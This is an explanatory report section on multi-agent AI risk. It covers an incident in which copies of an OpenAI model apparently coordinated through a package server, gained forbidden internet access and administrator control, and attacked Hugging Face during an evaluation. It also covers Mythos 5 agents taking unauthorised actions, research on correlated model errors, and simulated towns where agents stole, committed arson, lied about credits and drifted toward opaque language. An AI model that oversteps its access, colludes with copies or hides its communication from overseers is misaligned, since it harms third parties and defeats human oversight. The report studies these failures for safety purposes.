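The argument is sound within its limits, but the incident is only moderate evidence for it. The Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% that joined the attack were not a random sample of copies. Reading the board may have influenced them less than it seems. The figure still shows that nearly all the copies already inclined to cheat acted together, which is worrying in itself.

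The conditions were also unlike those in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reduced safeguards, including fewer refusals of hacking requests, and the classifiers were off. The Foundation, writing before it could use the two investigations, says that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring too. OpenAI says that its security monitoring was running and raised alerts, but that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not research runs like these. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, giving the model a commercial product's system prompt and scaffold could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. An operator that writes its own prompt and scaffold will not necessarily get the same protection.

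Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 have also coordinated when they shouldn't. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seven models were tested, but 17 of the actions came from runs of Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that Mythos 5 instances used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

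This incident was much smaller, and nothing suggests that hundreds of Mythos 5 agents organised themselves. But it involved another developer's model and another organisation's test environment, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI's training alone. The Foundation thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work as subagents, in which case the two incidents might share that cause. It finds this explanation less worrying than the alternative, which is that models discover on their own that other agents are useful as they get better at difficult tasks. Dropping one kind of training would not prevent that.

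### Whether OpenAI could have tested for it

OpenAI had the weights, chose the prompts and ran both the sandboxes and the package server, so it probably had as much control over its own copies as any developer could. It still did not foresee that they would form a group, because ExploitGym measures what one agent can do and OpenAI was looking only for that.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. After the outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. It fixed the vulnerability and restarted the evaluations two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders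 responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, so it repaired the server but did not address the agents' tendency to seek each other out. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for revealing almost nothing about its employees' reasoning, without which it is hard to judge whether letting the June run continue was a reasonable mistake.

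A small pilot would probably have missed the problem. If 6% of agents were inclined to join a board, the highest share compatible with a launch of 20,000, a random group of ten would have only about a 12% chance of including at least two of them. A better pilot would have used impossible tasks, long budgets and a shared server, the conditions that OpenAI now knows to matter. OpenAI could have afforded this, since it was about to launch tens of thousands of agents anyway, and the May and June episodes gave it good reason to think of such a test.

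The claim that developers can test their copies in advance assumes that the test itself does no harm, and in this case the test caused the harm. A realistic test of a group needs shared tools and enough time for agents to react to one another, and both also help a group to break out. OpenAI says that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is making this claim in hindsight, and it has to defend itself. If the claim is right, OpenAI could have stopped a group whose behavior it had failed to predict.

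OpenAI did not know at first that the attackers were its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files only on 20 July, after an alert about its own infrastructure. The two companies then worked out that they were investigating the same incident. Half of the evidence was on another company's servers, so a single developer's agents created the kind of blind spot that people usually expect when agents come from several developers.

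## Errors shared by models from different developers

Almost all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model. An operator worried about such uniformity can buy agents from several developers, hoping that one model will catch what another misses. This works only if the models tend to fail on different tasks. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving many models the same questions or programming tasks and comparing their mistakes. Failures overlap somewhat less between models from different developers, but they are still far from independent.

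Shared errors are dangerous partly because the agents' agreement looks like confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that several agents with the same blind spot will approve the same wrong answer, and that a human overseer will conclude the checks worked.

### How to count shared mistakes

Two models can agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure shared error, researchers look only at the questions both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. If each question has four options and the models spread their errors evenly and independently across the three wrong ones, they will match a third of the time. Agreement well above a third suggests that their errors are correlated.

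Models that choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question need not have anything special in common, because question writers include tempting wrong options on purpose. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the models that err and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models that both err will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share a mistake when they all gave the right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks (standard tests for models) inherited errors from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions, and on some of them all 37 chose the same option. The models may have been right on a few of these questions.

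Faulty answer keys probably don't explain most shared error, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' mean error per question by only 5.3%.

### Developer, model and accuracy

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly using answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options.

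When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Both baselines assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so part of the excess agreement comes from questions where some wrong options are more plausible than others.

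Kim and colleagues also estimated how agreement depended on the models' features. Agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher on HELM, and 6.6 points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models had the same developer. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was higher by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. This suggests that on HELM, two strong models from different developers would typically share more of their errors than two average models from the same developer.

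Incorrect answer keys could exaggerate the effect of accuracy on how often models share errors. A very accurate model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its apparent mistakes come from questions where the key is wrong. Good models agree on those questions because they give the correct answer.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models from nine developers, failures on a mix of maths, science and general-knowledge questions had an average correlation of 0.528 between models in the same developer's family and 0.459 between models in different families. On a harder set of questions, the gap narrowed, with correlations of 0.402 and 0.380.

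Two different models from one developer are not copies, however. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Models of one family were not distinguishably more alike than models of different families. By the variance formula given earlier, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are equivalent to about 1.65.

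Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a similar pattern when one agent handed its work to another. The two agents' failures were less closely linked when the second agent ran on a different model, but choosing a model from a different developer had no detectable further effect. Both results come from small models. Together with the narrow gap Chen found, they suggest that most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even if the same developer made it.

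People share errors too, but apparently fewer than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The study cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

### Predicting which models will fail together

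Comparing how models write might help an operator predict which ones will share errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 prompts with no single correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

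Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with scores for responses to unrelated prompts, which are naturally low. Any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format. Among pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of their similarity remains unexplained. It is hard to say how unusual that similarity is without people's responses to the same prompts.

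Similar meanings may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou looked for shared patterns in the raw text instead, using a file compressor. Write C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) for the compressed length of x and y joined together. The normalised compression distance between them is

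[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is close to 0 if y repeats the patterns in x, because the joined text then takes up little more space than one text alone, and close to 1 if the texts have no patterns in common. Two texts can also seem alike because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled each text, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that was predictable from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects how a model orders its text, which they treat as a clue to how it generates text.

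Tieman and Markou calculated this measure for all 703 pairs of 38 models, using 50 responses per model to each of the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts. They then ran the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks, asking every question five times. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how likely a model was to choose each option by mistake.

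On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer errors. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave nearly equal rates of 0.141 and 0.139.

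This is an improvement on embeddings, but a correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in rank. An operator could use the measure to shortlist models, but not to certify that two of them fail independently. Even the pairs that wrote least alike shared more errors than chance would predict.

### Programs by rival coding agents

Software engineers were studying whether independently written programs share errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on every output. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to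 launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, but on a million random inputs their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The agents ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed a first screen of 200 cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

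| | Programs by the same agent | Programs by different agents |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 221 | 907 |
| Pairs with a defined correlation | 52 | 158 |
| Failed on exactly the same inputs | 34 (65%) | 87 (55%) |
| Zero or negative correlation | 6 (12%) | 50 (32%) |

The percentages are shares of the 210 pairs formed by the 21 flawed programs. The other 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so most pairs include at least one of them and have no defined correlation. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a program that never fails has a standard deviation of zero, so the result is zero divided by zero.

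The other 918 pairs never failed together, so the table makes the whole group look worse than it was. Among the flawed programs, using different agents clearly helped, but more than half of those pairs still failed on identical inputs.

Different agents can use models from the same developer. OpenCode ran Google's Gemma models as well as Alibaba's Qwen, and the Gemini agent also runs on Google's models. None of the Codex programs that passed the screen ever failed, so the correlations don't measure how errors by OpenAI's models overlap with those by other developers' models.

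Many of the failures came from the same geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger if the points lie almost in a line. Other failures came from an ambiguity about angles in the specification that every agent received. A clearer specification might have prevented those failures, whichever models the agents ran on.

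### Why rival models err alike

Models' errors would be somewhat correlated even if their developers had nothing in common, because some tasks are hard for all models. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each of two models fails on 1% of the easy tasks and 19% of the hard ones. Each model then fails on 10% of tasks overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. But even if their failures are independent within each half, both fail on 0.01% of the easy tasks and 3.6% of the hard ones, or about 1.8% of all tasks.

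Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to one system that writes code and another that checks it. Let b be the probability that the first introduces a flaw on a given task and t the probability that the second misses it. If the two are independent on any given task, the share of tasks on which a flaw gets past both is

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E is the average over tasks, and the covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem argues that shared origins make the covariance larger, and lists several such origins:

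- Developers train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs by nine models, which found security flaws in at least 62% of them and broadly the same coding errors from every model.
- Some developers use distillation, in which one model learns from another's output and can pick up its mistakes. Two rivals that distil from the same model may end up with similar errors.
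- Developers check their models against the same tests. They have good reason to fix the weaknesses that these tests expose, while weaknesses that no test covers can survive in every model.

Using a model from another developer removes only some of these causes, since the public data stays the same. Distillation and other links between models can also be hard to detect from outside. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but knew of no public link between the two.

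Researchers don't know how much each cause contributes, because most leading developers keep their training data and methods secret. To find out, they would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as their data, and compare the errors.

### When a better shared system leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a system can lead to shared mistakes that someone might otherwise have caught. It can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if the system is more accurate than what it replaces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

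In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool and choose in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, who judge independently, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, and only one is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. For the algorithm, these figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so one of them gets the good candidate 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm gets the good candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter prefers the good candidate to the remaining bad one 70% of the time, so one of the firms gets the good candidate 60% + 40% × 70% =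 88% of the time.

Yet each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the algorithm, switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the good candidate from 40.5% to 42.5%. If the rival uses a recruiter, the same switch raises it from 44% to 50.5%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

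The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must on average be better than the second. Second, a less accurate rival must on average leave better candidates than a more accurate one would. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

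The proof begins with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. If the first firm has used it, the second prefers a fresh opinion to the next name on the same list. As the algorithm improves, this preference weakens, until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods. Write U_A and U_H for the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or a recruiter. For the second firm, the first letter gives its rival's method and the second letter its own. Indifference means that

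U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The left side is the firms' total when both use the algorithm. When both use recruiters, the total is U_H + U_HH, which is higher because a rival with a recruiter leaves better candidates for the other firm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but their total when both use it is still lower than with two recruiters.

The theorem does not cover every improvement. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the good candidate last only 5% of the time would raise the joint success rate to 95%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the overall risk in that market does not seem grave.

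When models from rival developers screen job applicants, their decisions are more alike than those of independent recruiters but less alike than those of firms sharing one algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of the difference may not be error, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

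### What a well-chosen mixture achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then combined the resulting programs by voting in groups of three or five. On average, voting gave 43–44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting gave less than 30%.

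In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, one program caused more than half of all failures, and just discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173.

Pairs of programs may be more reliable when their sources differ more. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired human-written programs with model-written ones. On one task, at a failure rate of one in 10,000, these pairs improved reliability about 6,300-fold, roughly twice the gain from pairing two model-written programs. In some groups, the human-written and model-written programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

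The choice of models also matters. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a varied group with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error. One example is weak evidence, but Chen also found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality.

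Adding models to a vote indiscriminately can make it less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

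Voting among models cannot correct an error when every model fails. All 67 models in Chen's largest comparison failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). Chen would have expected about 2.1% from the correlations between pairs of models. An operator that checks its models only two at a time can therefore underestimate how often they all fail together.

### From separate answers to interacting agents

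In nearly all of these studies, the models worked separately, so the studies could detect common causes of error but not the spread of errors between models or emergent dynamics. If the models had been in contact, one with the right answer might have corrected the others, or the majority might have persuaded it to change its answer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) notes that research on monoculture has concentrated on one-off decisions. When agents repeatedly act on a shared state, such as a market price, an error they share in one round can become input to the next.

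Tests that score answers as right or wrong also miss behaviour that is harmful only when combined with what other agents do. The copies of Claude that chose the same branch name made no factual mistake, and neither does a seller that matches a rival's price. Two models could make few of the same errors on an exam and still react in the same way when a price falls.

Anyone who can pay for access to a mixed group of models can test it in advance for common causes of error by comparing the models' mistakes, without the developers' help. Chen's reported experiments, which covered models from 21 developers, cost about $270. A firm could use the same method to check whether its coding model and its reviewing model miss the same known bugs, but rival shops can't use it if they don't know one another's models.

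## Emergence World: simulated towns run by one model or by four

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents treat each other over time, which can't be learned by comparing models' test answers for shared mistakes. It simulated five towns of ten agents each, with the same map, rules, tools and ten roles, and each town was meant to run for 15 days. Four of the towns used a single model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

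### Five towns with the same rules

Each agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and it died if the level reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to their neighbours, who voted on grants. They had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching a neighbour, stealing a neighbour's credits and setting fire to a building. The prompts and tool descriptions labelled these acts as crimes, but the software did not prevent them. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% support.

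The prompts gave agents some reason to fight. Every agent had a need for influence, which it could satisfy by writing a good blog post or by punching or intimidating someone. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create conflict, including physical confrontations. The number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use. The differences between towns are better evidence, because every town received the same prompts.

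| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Votes in favour of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | no votes cast |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | 63% |

The survivor counts and Claude's voting figure come from the paper. It shows total crimes only in a chart, so the crime totals come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*. The other three voting percentages come from the technology site KOCPC. Its figure for the mixed town is doubtful because Akkil and colleagues describe that town's percentage as close to 55%, and they describe anything lower than 55% as gridlock.

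The four single-model towns ended in very different ways, so running on one model does not in itself make a group peaceful or violent. In the GPT-5-mini town, all ten agents neglected their own survival and were dead within seven days. These deaths seem to have a common cause, since the copies shared a weakness and faced the same demand. The violence in the Grok town depended more on how the agents reacted to one another. One agent punched another, who hit back within the same minute, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. All the agents in that town were dead within four days.

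Copies of Claude agreed with one another far more than copies of Gemini did, but the 98% figure probably overstates their agreement. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, counting the proposer. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, which is close to the six that a proposer needed from others. If voting usually stopped there, up to three agents could have disagreed without voting.

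*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Claude was the safest model. This was true in terms of violence, theft and arson, and the Claude town had no crimes, but its agents did lie. Akkil and colleagues used an AI model to flag suspicious statements, then checked them against the towns' records. The most common lie was an agent's claim that it had no credits left and would die unless others sent some, when it actually had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. A lie sent to five neighbours counted five times, so the Claude agents may have lied on only a few occasions.

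### What the Claude agents did in the mixed town

In the paper's records, the mixed town's two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, took 8,168 actions between them, of which three were violations. Kade committed all three on the same day against the same neighbour. The records therefore show much less than Emergence AI describes when it writes that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

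The neighbour was Flora, a Gemini agent that had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day. By the tenth day it had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade then intimidated Flora once and called the theft tool against it twice. Lovely committed no violations.

Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than like adopting its neighbours' norms. An agent that had copied its neighbours' stealing would presumably also have stolen from neighbours who had done it no harm. There is also no sign that Claude agents learned to lie in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 lies there in total, none of them by a Claude agent, although Claude agents had lied among their own copies.

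Kade had the same role in the Claude town and committed no violations in 1,826 actions there, compared with three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, all in one episode. If such an episode had been equally likely at every action Kade took in either town, there would have been a 69% chance of it happening in the mixed town, so the counts alone are weak evidence that Kade changed. A better reason to think the other agents mattered is that nobody in the Claude town set fire to Kade's home.

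In one sense, behaviour did not carry over between the towns, because a developer that had watched only the Claude town would have predicted no thefts. But Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns and needed to act on it in only one. Anthropic could test this without a rival's model by adding a scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents.

### How much of the difference came from mixing

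Akkil and colleagues call the influence of neighbours on an agent's conduct "normative drift", and they see it working in both directions. They compared the share of each model's actions that were violations:

| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

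The fall for Gemini disappears when violations are counted per agent instead of per action. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 219 violations, or 73 each, compared with 683 crimes in the Gemini town, or 68 per agent. Violations made up a smaller share of actions in the mixed town because agents there took more actions of other kinds.

Grok's change is much larger, and it survives the switch to counting per agent, with about 3 violations each in the mixed town and 18 in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the surrounding "low-violation majority". That description fits, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's violations and most of the other residents committed few or none. (Elsewhere the paper describes the same town as having a high-violation majority, which its own figures contradict.)

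But the Grok agents may have behaved better in the mixed town for reasons other than their peaceful neighbours' influence. If much of the Grok town's violence came from Grok agents provoking one another, having fewer of them would reduce it, because ten agents form 45 pairs and three form only three. Their roles also differed. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok town, including the conflict mediator, but only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would follow each role from one town to the other, as the paper does for Kade.

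The mixed town had more crime and fewer survivors than the single-model towns would predict. If each agent had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town, the mixed town would have had about 260 crimes, but it had 352. If survival had matched the single-model towns, the two Claude and three Gemini agents would have lived, but only three agents did. Emergence AI suggests that a mixture may partially prevent runaway escalation, because the mixed town's results fell between the extremes, but any mixture can be expected to produce results somewhere in between.

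The comparison is rough, partly because the mixed town's number of crimes is uncertain. The paper reports 352 violations there but attributes only 237 to individual agents, and does not explain the difference. It also gives 28 arson attacks by Flora in one passage and 56 in another. If the total were 237, the mixed town would have done slightly better than 260.

Akkil and colleagues also base their idea of normative drift on crime in the mixed town, which rose quickly and then levelled off. They suggest the levelling off could reflect internal restraint. Emergence AI says it happened when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths could explain the change without any new norms, since only three agents were left and at least one of them had never committed a crime.

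All these figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times. They report that the general outcomes were consistent but the numbers varied, so a difference that rests on three actions by one agent could easily vanish or grow in another run. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and explicitly not as causal claims about the models, although the blog post partly undermines this caution by describing agents as learning unsafe norms.

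Emergence AI also chose models that were cheap for their time, because 15 days of constant activity is expensive, and it used a version of Grok without extended reasoning. The results are therefore not a basis for ranking the developers. The company builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In its post, it concludes that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures, meaning software that provably blocks forbidden actions. The study did not compare towns with and without such software, though the advice may still be good.

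### Why playing against copies can hide a tendency

Researchers who study cooperation distinguish self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, from cross-play, in which it plays against other models. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the results can differ. Suppose two players each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One model always cooperates. Another cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. In self-play, each model scores 3 every round because no copy defects first. Against an opponent that always defects, the first model scores 0 every round, while the second scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

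Self-play between cooperative models thus leaves their reaction to defection untested, however many copies the developer runs. The Claude town had the same limitation.

An early experiment with language models, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), used only single-model groups. The agents played a donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver loses, and they could see how others had recently behaved. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o. When agents could give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also differed between runs of the same model, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single run of a simulated town. The experiment did not test how a cooperative Claude group would treat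 a GPT-4o newcomer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) came closer to cross-play in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic fixed strategies. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile tournaments, where this badly hurt their scores. Google's exploited cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. Each developer's models kept a recognisable style across the tournaments, which is some evidence that agents don't simply absorb the norms of whatever group they join. However, these were short games with only two possible moves, and the towns offered far more ways to influence a neighbour.

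### Whether agents treat copies differently

If models recognised and favoured their own copies, a mixed group might split into camps by developer. There is evidence of both behaviours in simpler settings. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own text from text by other models and humans better than chance. Models trained to do this better also rated their own text more favourably.

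In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which everyone can contribute to a shared pot. They told the models either that the other players were copies of themselves or only that they were other AI agents. The label changed how much the models cooperated, but whether they cooperated more or less depended on the setting. Copies do not always side with one another. For example, copies of Claude fought each other in Anthropic's turf war.

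The towns provide little evidence about whether agents favour neighbours that run on the same model. Each agent's prompt named its own model, but the list of residents gave only the neighbours' names, approximate wealth and location. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical study of the mixed town that built on four earlier papers by residents. Akkil and colleagues present this as a research programme run by the two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade, but Kade had written only one of the four papers, and Lovely may have cited it because it was relevant. Detecting favouritism would require varying whether agents know which neighbours share their model.

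### The follow-up with newer models

Emergence AI released the results of a second experiment on 15 September 2026. The experiment had seven single-model towns and one mixed town, according to *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit. It used newer and often stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and added models from Chinese and French developers to those from the four American ones. Barkley counts seven towns in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

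The main change was that the researchers attacked the towns. On the fourth day, they sent phishing messages that promised free credits to agents that ran a piece of code. On the tenth, they sent a forged letter from the town hall with the claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On the thirteenth, they added a search tool, openly labelled as the product of a hack, that let anyone read the others' private diaries. Qubit reports that agents recognised the phishing as a scam but still fell for it.

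Such attacks are a useful test for common causes because ten copies receive the same bait at about the same time. Finding out whether a mixed town resists better would require comparing how many agents in each town took the bait, and whether those agents were the first to see it or had followed a neighbour. The press accounts do not give that comparison.

The agents' language changed in every town as the weeks passed, and the change differed by model. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini agents became long-winded and full of jargon. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. That is a strong reading, since colleagues who work together for weeks also develop shorthand without wanting to hide anything.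 Whatever the motive, a human overseer has trouble reading such messages, and testing one copy for an hour would not have revealed the problem.

The all-Grok town, this time running Grok 4.3, again ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. Because the weakness recurred among ten new copies of a later version, it is less likely to have been bad luck in one run. xAI could have found it in advance by running such a town itself.

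### Testing a town that nobody owns

Emergence AI tested its mixed town without having trained any of the models. The harder problem for an operator is choosing which mixture to test. The first study tried one, but ten residents can be divided among four models in 286 ways, or just over a million (4¹⁰) if it matters which model gets which role.

Testing only one mixture of models cannot separate the effect of living with other developers' models from the effect of living with Flora. Kade might have stayed peaceful for 15 days with GPT-5-mini and Grok agents, and might have retaliated just as readily against a Claude agent that burned down Kade's home. Six two-model towns would cover every pairing of the four models, and repeating each several times would show how much the results vary by chance. These towns would still differ from a real marketplace, which would contain agents with prompts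 that the operator had never seen.

Akkil and colleagues think early warning is feasible for problems that such tests miss, because the towns' crime records diverged within the first week. But Emergence AI's post warns that a group may collapse too suddenly for anyone to intervene. A weekly review would have come too late for the Grok town, but a daily one would have found five offenders on the first evening.

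## RealPage: competing landlords using one pricing vendor

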